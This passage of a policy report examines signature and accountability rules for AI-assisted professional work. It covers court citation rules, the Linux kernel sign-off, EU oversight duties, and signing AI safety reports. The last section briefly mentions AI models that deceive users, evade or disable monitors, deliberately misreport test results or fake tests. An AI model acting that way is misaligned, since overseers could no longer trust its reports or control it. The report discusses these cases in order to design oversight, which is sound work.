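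#### The Justice Department's memo

On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for federal prosecutors who evaluate how well companies that develop or use AI comply with the law. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the department disclaims any role as a "general regulator" of AI in the nine-page memo.

Under a Department of Justice memo, prosecutors are to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed, decided and warned about, and of what the AI did. In *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, Robinson (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that changes the price in a supplier's contract, emails the supplier and places an order overnight. Prosecutors might ask whether independent staff could reconstruct those steps across several systems,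 and whether the company could preserve the evidence once an investigation began. The memo creates no new legal duty and prescribes no method of record-keeping, but a company with no records will have more trouble showing that its controls worked.

A law firm may choose zero data retention, an arrangement in which an AI provider does not store a customer's instructions or the AI's answers, to protect its clients' secrets. The memo tells prosecutors to ask whether that choice was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence. A firm can protect secrets and preserve evidence by keeping its own secure copy. Opponents would not necessarily get access to that copy, since a New York decision cited by Williams conditionally protected a litigant's instructions to an AI as trial preparation material.

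Robinson also reports that, under the memo, telling an AI system to "follow the law" does not by itself show that a company's controls are effective. The same is true of telling signers to check the AI's work. The firm in *Withers* had told its lawyers to do so before one of them filed fabrications.

### Proposals to amend Rule 11

Some scholars want to change Rule 11. Jessica Gunder argued in 2024 that the rule was a poor match for generative AI, partly because she expected judges to punish only lawyers who knew a statement was false or ignored obvious facts. Judges have been less forgiving than she predicted. Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, found that many had sanctioned lawyers for unintentionally citing fictitious cases. But the fines ranged from only $250 to $7,500, and lawyers continued to cite fictitious cases.

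Rodriguez proposes four amendments:

- clarify what a reasonable inquiry means for AI output
- let judges who act on their own initiative impose sanctions without finding bad faith
- remove the 21-day waiting period for fabricated authorities
- give judges more freedom to compensate the people harmed

The clarification would be useful because it alone would tell a signer how much to check. The drafters should probably put the details in a committee note, because Rule 11's main text has hardly changed since 1993 and AI tools change every few months. The rule's text could require a person to verify every authority by a reliable method and to search for contrary authority. The note could explain which methods are reliable.

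The change on bad faith would matter most in courts where judges must now find bad faith before punishing a lawyer on their own initiative, as Judge Castel had to in *Mata*. That requirement protects lawyers who had no chance to withdraw a mistake, but it is a poor fit for a duty of inquiry because a lawyer can act in good faith and still check nothing.

Rule 11's waiting period makes skipping the check less risky, because a lawyer can file an unchecked brief and withdraw it without a penalty under that rule if the other side notices the errors. But it also gets false citations out of a case quickly, without a separate dispute over sanctions. A compromise would be to keep the waiting period but make the lawyer pay what the opponent spent on finding the errors.

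Compensation of that kind may be the most useful of the proposals. Under Rule 11, judges who act without a motion can't currently order a lawyer to pay the opponent's legal fees. In *Noland*, the opposing lawyers didn't warn the court about 21 fabricated quotations. Opponents would have more reason to check if they could recover the cost. They are also well placed to notice an omitted case, because they are looking for decisions that help their own side.

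### A checklist for signers

For a US court filing, the best approach at present is the proportionate standard with a fixed minimum: software compares every quotation with its source, a person reads every authority the argument depends on, and a person searches for contrary authority without relying on the drafting AI. In California, the signer must read the other authorities too. The table lists what a signer should be able to show if a judge asks, and which items the law already requires.

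| What the signer should be able to show | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The signer made the final judgment | Required in federal trial courts by Rule 11, under *Pavelic* |
| Someone made a reasonable inquiry into the law and the facts before filing | Required in federal trial courts, but Rule 11 lists no steps |
| The responsible lawyer read every cited authority | Required in California's state courts; good practice elsewhere |
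| A human checked the citations, quotations and statements about the record | Required in the Tenth Circuit from January 2027; other courts' rules vary |
| The filing discloses any directly adverse controlling authority the lawyer knows of | Required by professional conduct rules |
| A person searched for missing authority without relying on the drafting AI | Proposal, in line with the New York City Bar Association's advice |
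| The signer understands what the tool does well and badly | ABA advice; required in New York where a judge has adopted the model rule |
| The firm tested this version of the tool on this kind of task | Proposal; under ABA Opinion 512, good results can justify less checking |
| A log lists what each person checked, against which source, and for how long | Proposal for court filings; similar evidence could rebut Colorado's presumption once its rules are in force |
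| The firm kept the AI's first draft and a list of the material it used | Proposal for court filings; California requires similar records for police reports |
| The firm can reconstruct what it told an AI agent to do and what the agent did | Proposal; federal prosecutors may ask companies about this, but the memo creates no duty |
| The firm regularly checks a random sample of finished work | Proposal for drafted text; established practice in machine review of documents |

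## Whether signature duties help or undermine AI-assisted oversight

A signature duty can encourage or discourage AI-assisted checking. A lawyer who must sign a brief has good reason to want an AI verifier that catches errors. But if the duty also requires the lawyer to read every cited case, the verifier saves no reading, and the firm may decide not to pay for it.

### Someone to answer for the work

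The most basic argument for signature duties is that nobody can discipline an AI or take away its licence. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that an AI checking its own output addresses correctness but not accountability. On this view, high-stakes work would need a person who understands the content and accepts responsibility for its use, even if the check were perfect.

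A company could accept responsibility instead of an individual signer. A client harmed by a faulty report can often sue the firm whether or not an individual signed it. A named signer is most useful before any harm occurs, for example when they refuse to release a report whose sources they can't open. The argument for requiring a named signer is therefore strongest where the signer has the power to refuse.

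A human signer may also catch an error that the drafter and the verifier share, such as an outdated filing deadline. This works only if the signer relies on something other than the AI's account, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that many people won't.

Signers can also insist on work that is easy to check. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most web servers, has a rule that fits this argument. Contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to the code they submit. The line certifies, under the Developer Certificate of Origin, that they have the right to submit it under the project's licence. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* document bars AI agents from adding the line. A human must add it, review all the AI-generated code, and take full responsibility for the contribution.

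The rule leaves AI plenty to do. An AI that finds a significant bug must try to build a reproducer, a test that triggers the bug. It must then write a fix, test it, and list anything it couldn't build or test, but it may never send the report. The person who submits the fix gets a test they can run again, which is much easier to review than a bare claim that the code has a bug. The kernel's developers say these steps are needed because unverified reports waste the time of maintainers, who decide which code to accept. So the demand for checkable work may come as much from the people who receive it as from the people who sign it.

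It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the rule followed a discussion at a 2025 meeting of maintainers. Sasha Levin, a kernel developer, promised to write it down but did not commit to enforcing it. The rule came out with Linux 7.0, along with an "Assisted-by" tag for disclosing AI help.

### Do penalties keep people checking?

Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, argues that penalties have kept lawyers checking while some other fields are being overwhelmed. In Cao's model, inspecting a piece of work is worthwhile if the inspection's reliability (from 0 to 1) times the stakes at least equals its cost. The model is about distinguishing work based on long human learning from AI output that resembles it, but the same arithmetic applies to finding errors.

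Checking the 40-citation brief takes 6 hours and 40 minutes, or $2,000 at $300 an hour. If the check is 70% reliable, it pays only when the lawyer expects an unchecked brief to cost at least $2,860. A $5,000 fine, as in *Mata*, would be enough on its own only if more than half of unchecked briefs led to one. But if losing a licence would cost the lawyer $1 million, a 0.3% chance of losing it is enough. A signature duty backed by a licensing board can therefore keep checking worthwhile even when the fines are small.

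Cao contrasts lawyers with the reviewers of scientific papers. Of 300 submissions examined from ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference, at least 50 contained fabricated citations that three to five expert reviewers had missed. The reviewers could have looked up any given reference, but they had too many papers to check them all. They also don't certify the citations, and they seldom face consequences for missing a fabricated one.

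The comparison supports Cao's explanation but doesn't establish it, since the two fields differ in many other ways. Cao infers from court sanctions and orders issued in 2023 that lawyers now check AI-drafted briefs, but doesn't measure how many do. Liu and colleagues' count of filings with fabricated citations kept rising after those sanctions, although growing AI use may explain the increase.

### When a promise to pay is too small

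Contracts can also penalise bad work. Bauer's model, published in September 2026, concerns firms that sell AI-assisted work and claim to have people who can step in when the AI fails. Clients can't see whether those people are capable of it. A firm could show that they are by promising a large payment if the work fails, because a firm without capable people would expect to pay too often. The danger in the model is that courts will enforce too small a payment, not that penalties will be so high that oversight stops being real.

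The promise must meet three conditions:

- It compensates the client on average, even though the client can't always prove that the work failed.
- The firm has enough capital and insurance to pay it.
- A court will enforce it.

Suppose an audit client can normally prove a failure 82% of the time, but only 49% of the time when the auditors and their reviewers rely on the same AI model, because they may share its mistakes. To compensate the client for a $100,000 loss on average, the firm must then promise about $204,000 for a proven failure. If a court enforces only the actual loss, the client recovers an average of $49,000.

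English courts can enforce a promised payment larger than the actual loss if it protects a legitimate interest and is not out of all proportion to that interest. Bauer assumes that a court would recognise working human backup as such an interest only where a promise of the size people expect could show that the backup is real. This makes the law partly circular. If everyone expects courts to enforce only the actual loss, no promise can show that the backup is real, clients won't pay extra for it, and courts find no legitimate interest to protect.

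The model expresses this with a formula for the multiple of the actual loss that people will expect courts to enforce next:

next multiple = 1 + U × F(m)

Here m is the multiple people expect now, and F(m) is the share of cases in which a promise of that size is enough. U is the extra multiple that courts allow when they recognise the interest. Bauer sets U at 3 for England. If people expect a multiple of 2, that is enough in about 46% of Bauer's cases, so the next multiple is 1 + 3 × 0.46, or about 2.4, and the multiple keeps rising until it reaches 4. If they expect 1.5, which is below the tipping point of 1.77, that is enough in only about 1% of cases, and the multiple falls back to 1.

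Bauer concludes that the United States and Austria stay at 1, where no promise can prove that the backup is real. England, India and individually negotiated German business contracts could settle at either level. If insurers withdrew enough cover for long enough, an English market could fall below the tipping point, and restoring the cover wouldn't bring the market back. This is a current concern because insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

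The model depends heavily on its assumption about courts. Bauer knows of no decision that recognises an interest in keeping human capability, and one ruling against the idea would remove the higher level in that court's country. The numbers come from a few legal sources and assumed cases. Firms might also avoid the limit by writing the payment as a price adjustment, which would limit the harm to the cost of drafting it that way. Lean has checked part of the model's logic, but that doesn't show that the assumptions fit real courts.

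Even if these doubts are justified, a penalty equal to the harm is too small if people often can't prove that the harm happened. Professional discipline avoids some of this problem because, as the court in *Duncan* made clear, a licensing board doesn't have to wait for a loss.

### What Article 14 asks of a human overseer

Bauer wrote the model with Article 14 of the EU AI Act in mind. The article requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, overrule it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

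These duties concern what the overseer can do, so a signature from someone who couldn't overrule the system would not satisfy them. Bauer describes draft guidelines in which the European Commission takes a similar view, that putting a person between the system and the decision does not make the system less high-risk if that person can't overturn its output. A regulator can easily confirm that a company appointed and trained an overseer, but would have to test whether that person can recognise a wrong output, for example by deliberately inserting errors.

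The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, credit, education and justice from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. It has also postponed the duties for AI in certain regulated products, to August 2, 2028. Bauer argues that until late 2027, only contracts can settle whether the human backup is real. But Bauer overlooks the professional rules that bind many of the people involved, such as auditors, regardless of the Act's timetable.

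### Blame without control

The best-known objection to putting a person in charge of an automated system comes from *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, even though they may have had little control over it, and this protects the technology's reputation.

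One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a pipe that clogged. Early news reports mostly blamed the operators.

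Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on that model, but not yet on this plane. Under the certification standards, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a failed handover can only be the pilot's failure. A supplier of legal AI could similarly protect itself by telling customers to verify every answer.

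Elish writes about public blame, not legal liability, and accepts that automation has made flying much safer. Operators do not always become crumple zones. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses, and the press and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and investigators had studied the causes for months before the story became public.

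A signer is more exposed to blame than those technicians, because signing identifies the responsible person in advance. A junior doctor with 20 AI-drafted notes to sign before going home can't redesign the software or reduce the number of patients, but the doctor's name is on every note. Ben Green raised a related problem in 2022 about policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. If people can't provide that oversight, the policy may only make a bad algorithm look acceptable. Gaube and colleagues cite Green to support the point that effective oversight is sometimes not humanly possible.

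These objections apply to rules that give people responsibility without control, a flaw that a well-written signature rule can avoid. In Gaube and colleagues' framework, an overseer needs enough understanding to see when to act and enough control to do so. The framework also spreads oversight over several levels, so that one person corrects individual outputs while others watch for patterns of error and can redesign the system. A signature rule could apply this framework by letting the signer refuse without penalty and by making the firm liable for the workload it sets. Rule 11 has partly done this since 1993 by making law firms share liability. Utah, by contrast, has protected its named prescribers from discipline.

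### Reasons to avoid a useful check

Personal liability may also discourage signers from using a good verifier, because the verifier leaves a record. Suppose it flags 17 citations and a lawyer dismisses them all, but one flag was right. The log is evidence that the lawyer was warned. A lawyer who never ran the verifier could call the same error an honest mistake. Someone worried about discipline might therefore skip the check, or run it on a private account and keep no copy.

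A court could remove this incentive by treating a recorded reason for dismissing a flag as evidence of care, and failure to use an easy, reliable check as evidence of carelessness. It should not penalize every wrong dismissal, because most flags will be false alarms when errors are rare.

Software developers seem happy to use such tools. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% of developers had used AI to understand a proposed change or guide their review of it, and 89% checked whether AI comments on the changes they reviewed were valid. But developers rarely have a licence to lose, so lawyers and doctors may be more cautious.

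### Work that nobody can judge

A rule that requires signers to judge the work themselves also excludes work that no available signer understands. Suppose an AI designs a control system for a power grid by a method that no engineer can follow. If an engineer has to judge the design, nobody can properly sign it, even if it would cause fewer blackouts than the present system. Sometimes this is the right result, because the rule exists to stop people from vouching for things they can't assess. But the rule does harm when it blocks AI work that is better than anything people could produce.

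One way around the problem is to change what the person certifies. In the framework of *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a person approves a written "verification contract" that sets out what the program must do before an AI writes any code. The person then reviews counterexamples (cases where the program seems to break the contract) and reads an assurance report before release. None of these documents grows with the amount of code. The person must judge whether the contract captures what the users need and whether to accept any risk that the report lists as unverified. If the AI that wrote the program made those judgments, it would be certifying its own work.

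The framework's tests showed that a person also needs to see the evidence behind a verdict. Independent checks blocked some correct programs, almost always because a test was invalid. A person who can see which tests the coding AI disputes, and why, can resolve such cases quickly. For the power grid, an engineer might certify a list of safety limits and the tests that check the design against them. But if the list left out a rare kind of storm, the design could pass every test and still fail in such a storm.

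Competent signers may also become scarcer. Cao cites research in which employment of early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers, while experienced workers kept their jobs. If junior lawyers no longer learn by researching briefs, fewer people in 20 years will be able to tell when an AI's research looks wrong. A signature duty gives firms some reason to keep training juniors, but a firm that can hire signers trained elsewhere may leave the cost of training to competitors.

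### A test of the capacity argument in software

The capacity argument is that a person can check only so much, so a personal duty to check everything limits how much useful work AI can do. One software company is a good test because it roughly doubled its developers' output and let AI take over much of the review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026.

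In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to double the number of changes per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2. The study attributes a roughly 1.5-fold increase to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, and AI may or may not have caused it.

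The company also had more developers, so the total number of changes grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The table uses these percentages to estimate what happened for every 100 changes the company made before.

| | Before | April 2026 |
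|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a human | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a human who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any human | 11 | 99 |

If the company had required human review of every change, its output would have roughly doubled instead of tripling, because its reviewers could have handled about 211 changes at their April 2026 pace. The limit would have been much tighter if only reviews with a comment counted. The median reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled, while their commented reviews stayed at about three a month. Reviewers sometimes read carefully and find nothing to say, but this pattern looks a good deal like signing becoming a formality.

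Code quality did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. On this evidence, human review of every change may have added less than its defenders think.

He and colleagues are more cautious. They see no sudden drop in quality, but counting reversals and quick fixes misses many defects, security problems, and code that will be hard to maintain. People reverse only the mistakes they notice, and they may notice fewer if they read less of the code. The study also can't show what would have happened if the same reviewers had been personally liable.

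The result doesn't carry over easily to signed professional work. A developer can often reverse a bad change within minutes. But a court may already have relied on a false citation by the time someone finds it, and a walkway's collapse can't be undone. A company could reasonably let AI approve changes that are easy to undo and keep human review for the rest.

Review has become thinner elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* analyses open-source projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on changes with visible AI use as they had written on all changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. The Linux kernel still requires a person to review all AI-generated code, so its capacity problem will grow as AI writes more of the kernel's code. The project can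 accept code more slowly than AI could write it, but a company with competitors may find that harder.

### Signing an AI safety report

Suppose an AI company tests a new model on 40,000 simulated tasks to see whether it deceives users or evades monitoring. An older model reads the records and drafts a safety report. Another model checks the draft, and the head of safety signs it before the company releases the new model.

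If the signature only makes the head of safety personally liable, they could sign after reading the verifier's summary. If it also requires them to do all the checking themselves, they must read 40,000 records. At five minutes each, that takes 3,333 hours, or about 20 months of full-time work. The company would release the model long before then, or somebody would sign without reading them all.

A duty of personal judgment is more realistic. The head of safety could certify four things:

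- The company ran the listed tests on the version it plans to release.
- The figures in the report match the test records.
- The report identifies the important risks that nobody tested.
- The evidence is good enough to justify the release.

Ordinary software can check most of the first two points by comparing version numbers and recounting results. Finding untested risks requires people who make their own list before reading the AI's. The decision to release the model belongs to the signer, who can use AI critiques of the evidence but shouldn't accept a verdict without reasons.

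This case is harder than a legal brief. The models that draft and check the report may be closely related to the model under test, so they may share its blind spots. A model might also misreport results deliberately, and the *Comprehension Audits* paper cites research in which AI systems faked tests or got around controls. The signer should therefore draw on records that none of the models can alter. Sampling also helps less than usual, because a single misdescribed record could show the most dangerous behaviour. If the signer reads 300 random records and finds that the AI described them all correctly, the AI could still have misdescribed up to about 1% of the 40,000, or 400 records. The signer should therefore also read every record of certain kinds, such as any in which the tested model disabled a monitor.

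The head of safety works for a company that wants to release the model. If they can't delay the release, their signature makes them a crumple zone. They also need colleagues who understand the work, and it is becoming less certain that they will have them. The same paper reports that AI writes at least 75% of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development. A person approves the results, but the definition of "leads" doesn't require that person to understand the work.

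#### Testing whether people understand the work

The paper reports finding no published assurance scheme for frontier AI that makes evidence of human understanding a condition for continuing development. It proposes one. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The auditors would give short notice, and the meeting might last 90 minutes. The researchers could use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions. Each important part of the work would need at least one researcher who could explain it, including how the code behaves and why the team made the main decisions. The researchers wouldn't have to explain what happens inside a neural network beyond what the field understands.

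If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands that work. Repeated failures can suspend a unit's authority to release anything. To avoid creating scapegoats, the proposal puts these consequences on the organisation and bars it from punishing the individuals. Responsibility for understanding also belongs to the team, because no single person can answer for everything in a large AI project.

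The auditors need to check only a sample of projects. If a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. The audits are therefore good at detecting a general loss of understanding but could easily miss the one project behind a particular safety report.

Nobody has tried the scheme at an AI company, and auditors who depend on the company for access may hesitate to fail it. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither commitment includes testing what staff understand. A signature gives one person the duty to decide, and an audit would complement it by testing whether the people advising that person know what they built.

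### Which duties to keep personal

Some rules require a signature before the AI starts work. *Mandato* (2026) describes a design in which a person digitally signs a mandate that lists what an AI agent may do and which kinds of action it may take unattended. Software then blocks anything outside the mandate and keeps a record. The paper relates this to Article 14, because the record shows who decided that the agent could act without supervision. The design limits the agent's authority but doesn't improve its judgment, so an agent with permission to pay invoices of up to $5,000 could still pay the same $4,000 invoice twice.

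The table compares this design with the others by what each one keeps personal.

| Rule | What stays personal | Supports AI checking when | Fails or blocks it when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | Liability | Errors come to light and cost the signer more than a good check | Errors stay hidden, or the signer can't control the system |
| Federal Rule 11 since 1993 | The signer's judgment, while the firm shares liability | The AI points to evidence the signer can open | There are too many decisions to think about each one |
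| California's rule on citations | Liability, judgment and checking | The document is short and AI provides an extra check | The work grows faster than anyone can read |
| Linux sign-off | Responsibility and review of AI-generated code | The AI supplies tests that the submitter can rerun | AI writes more code than people can review |
| Verification contract | Judgment about the requirements and the remaining risk | The requirements are complete and the tests are valid | Someone left out an important requirement |
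| Signed mandate | Judgment about what the AI may do alone | The permitted actions are limited and easy to reverse | Serious harm is possible within the limits |
| Comprehension audit | Understanding, shared by a team | A failed audit really stops a release | Auditors depend on the company's goodwill |

For most professional documents, it is probably best for the signer to exercise personal judgment and share liability with the firm, while AI does as much of the checking as its record in testing justifies. Personally checking every item makes sense for short documents with serious consequences, such as a brief, but the head of safety could never finish a safety report that way. Liability alone is too weak where errors rarely come to light, as with most missed errors in AI safety reports.

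Requiring signers to make their own judgments doesn't stop a firm from giving one signer hundreds of decisions a day. A regulator could limit the number, as the US does for cervical slides, and base the limit on measured performance. If a careful decision about an AI-checked document takes 30 minutes, someone who can concentrate for six hours a day can make 12. A firm that needs 60 signatures a day would have to employ five signers or use tests with deliberately planted errors to show that its signers can safely decide faster.
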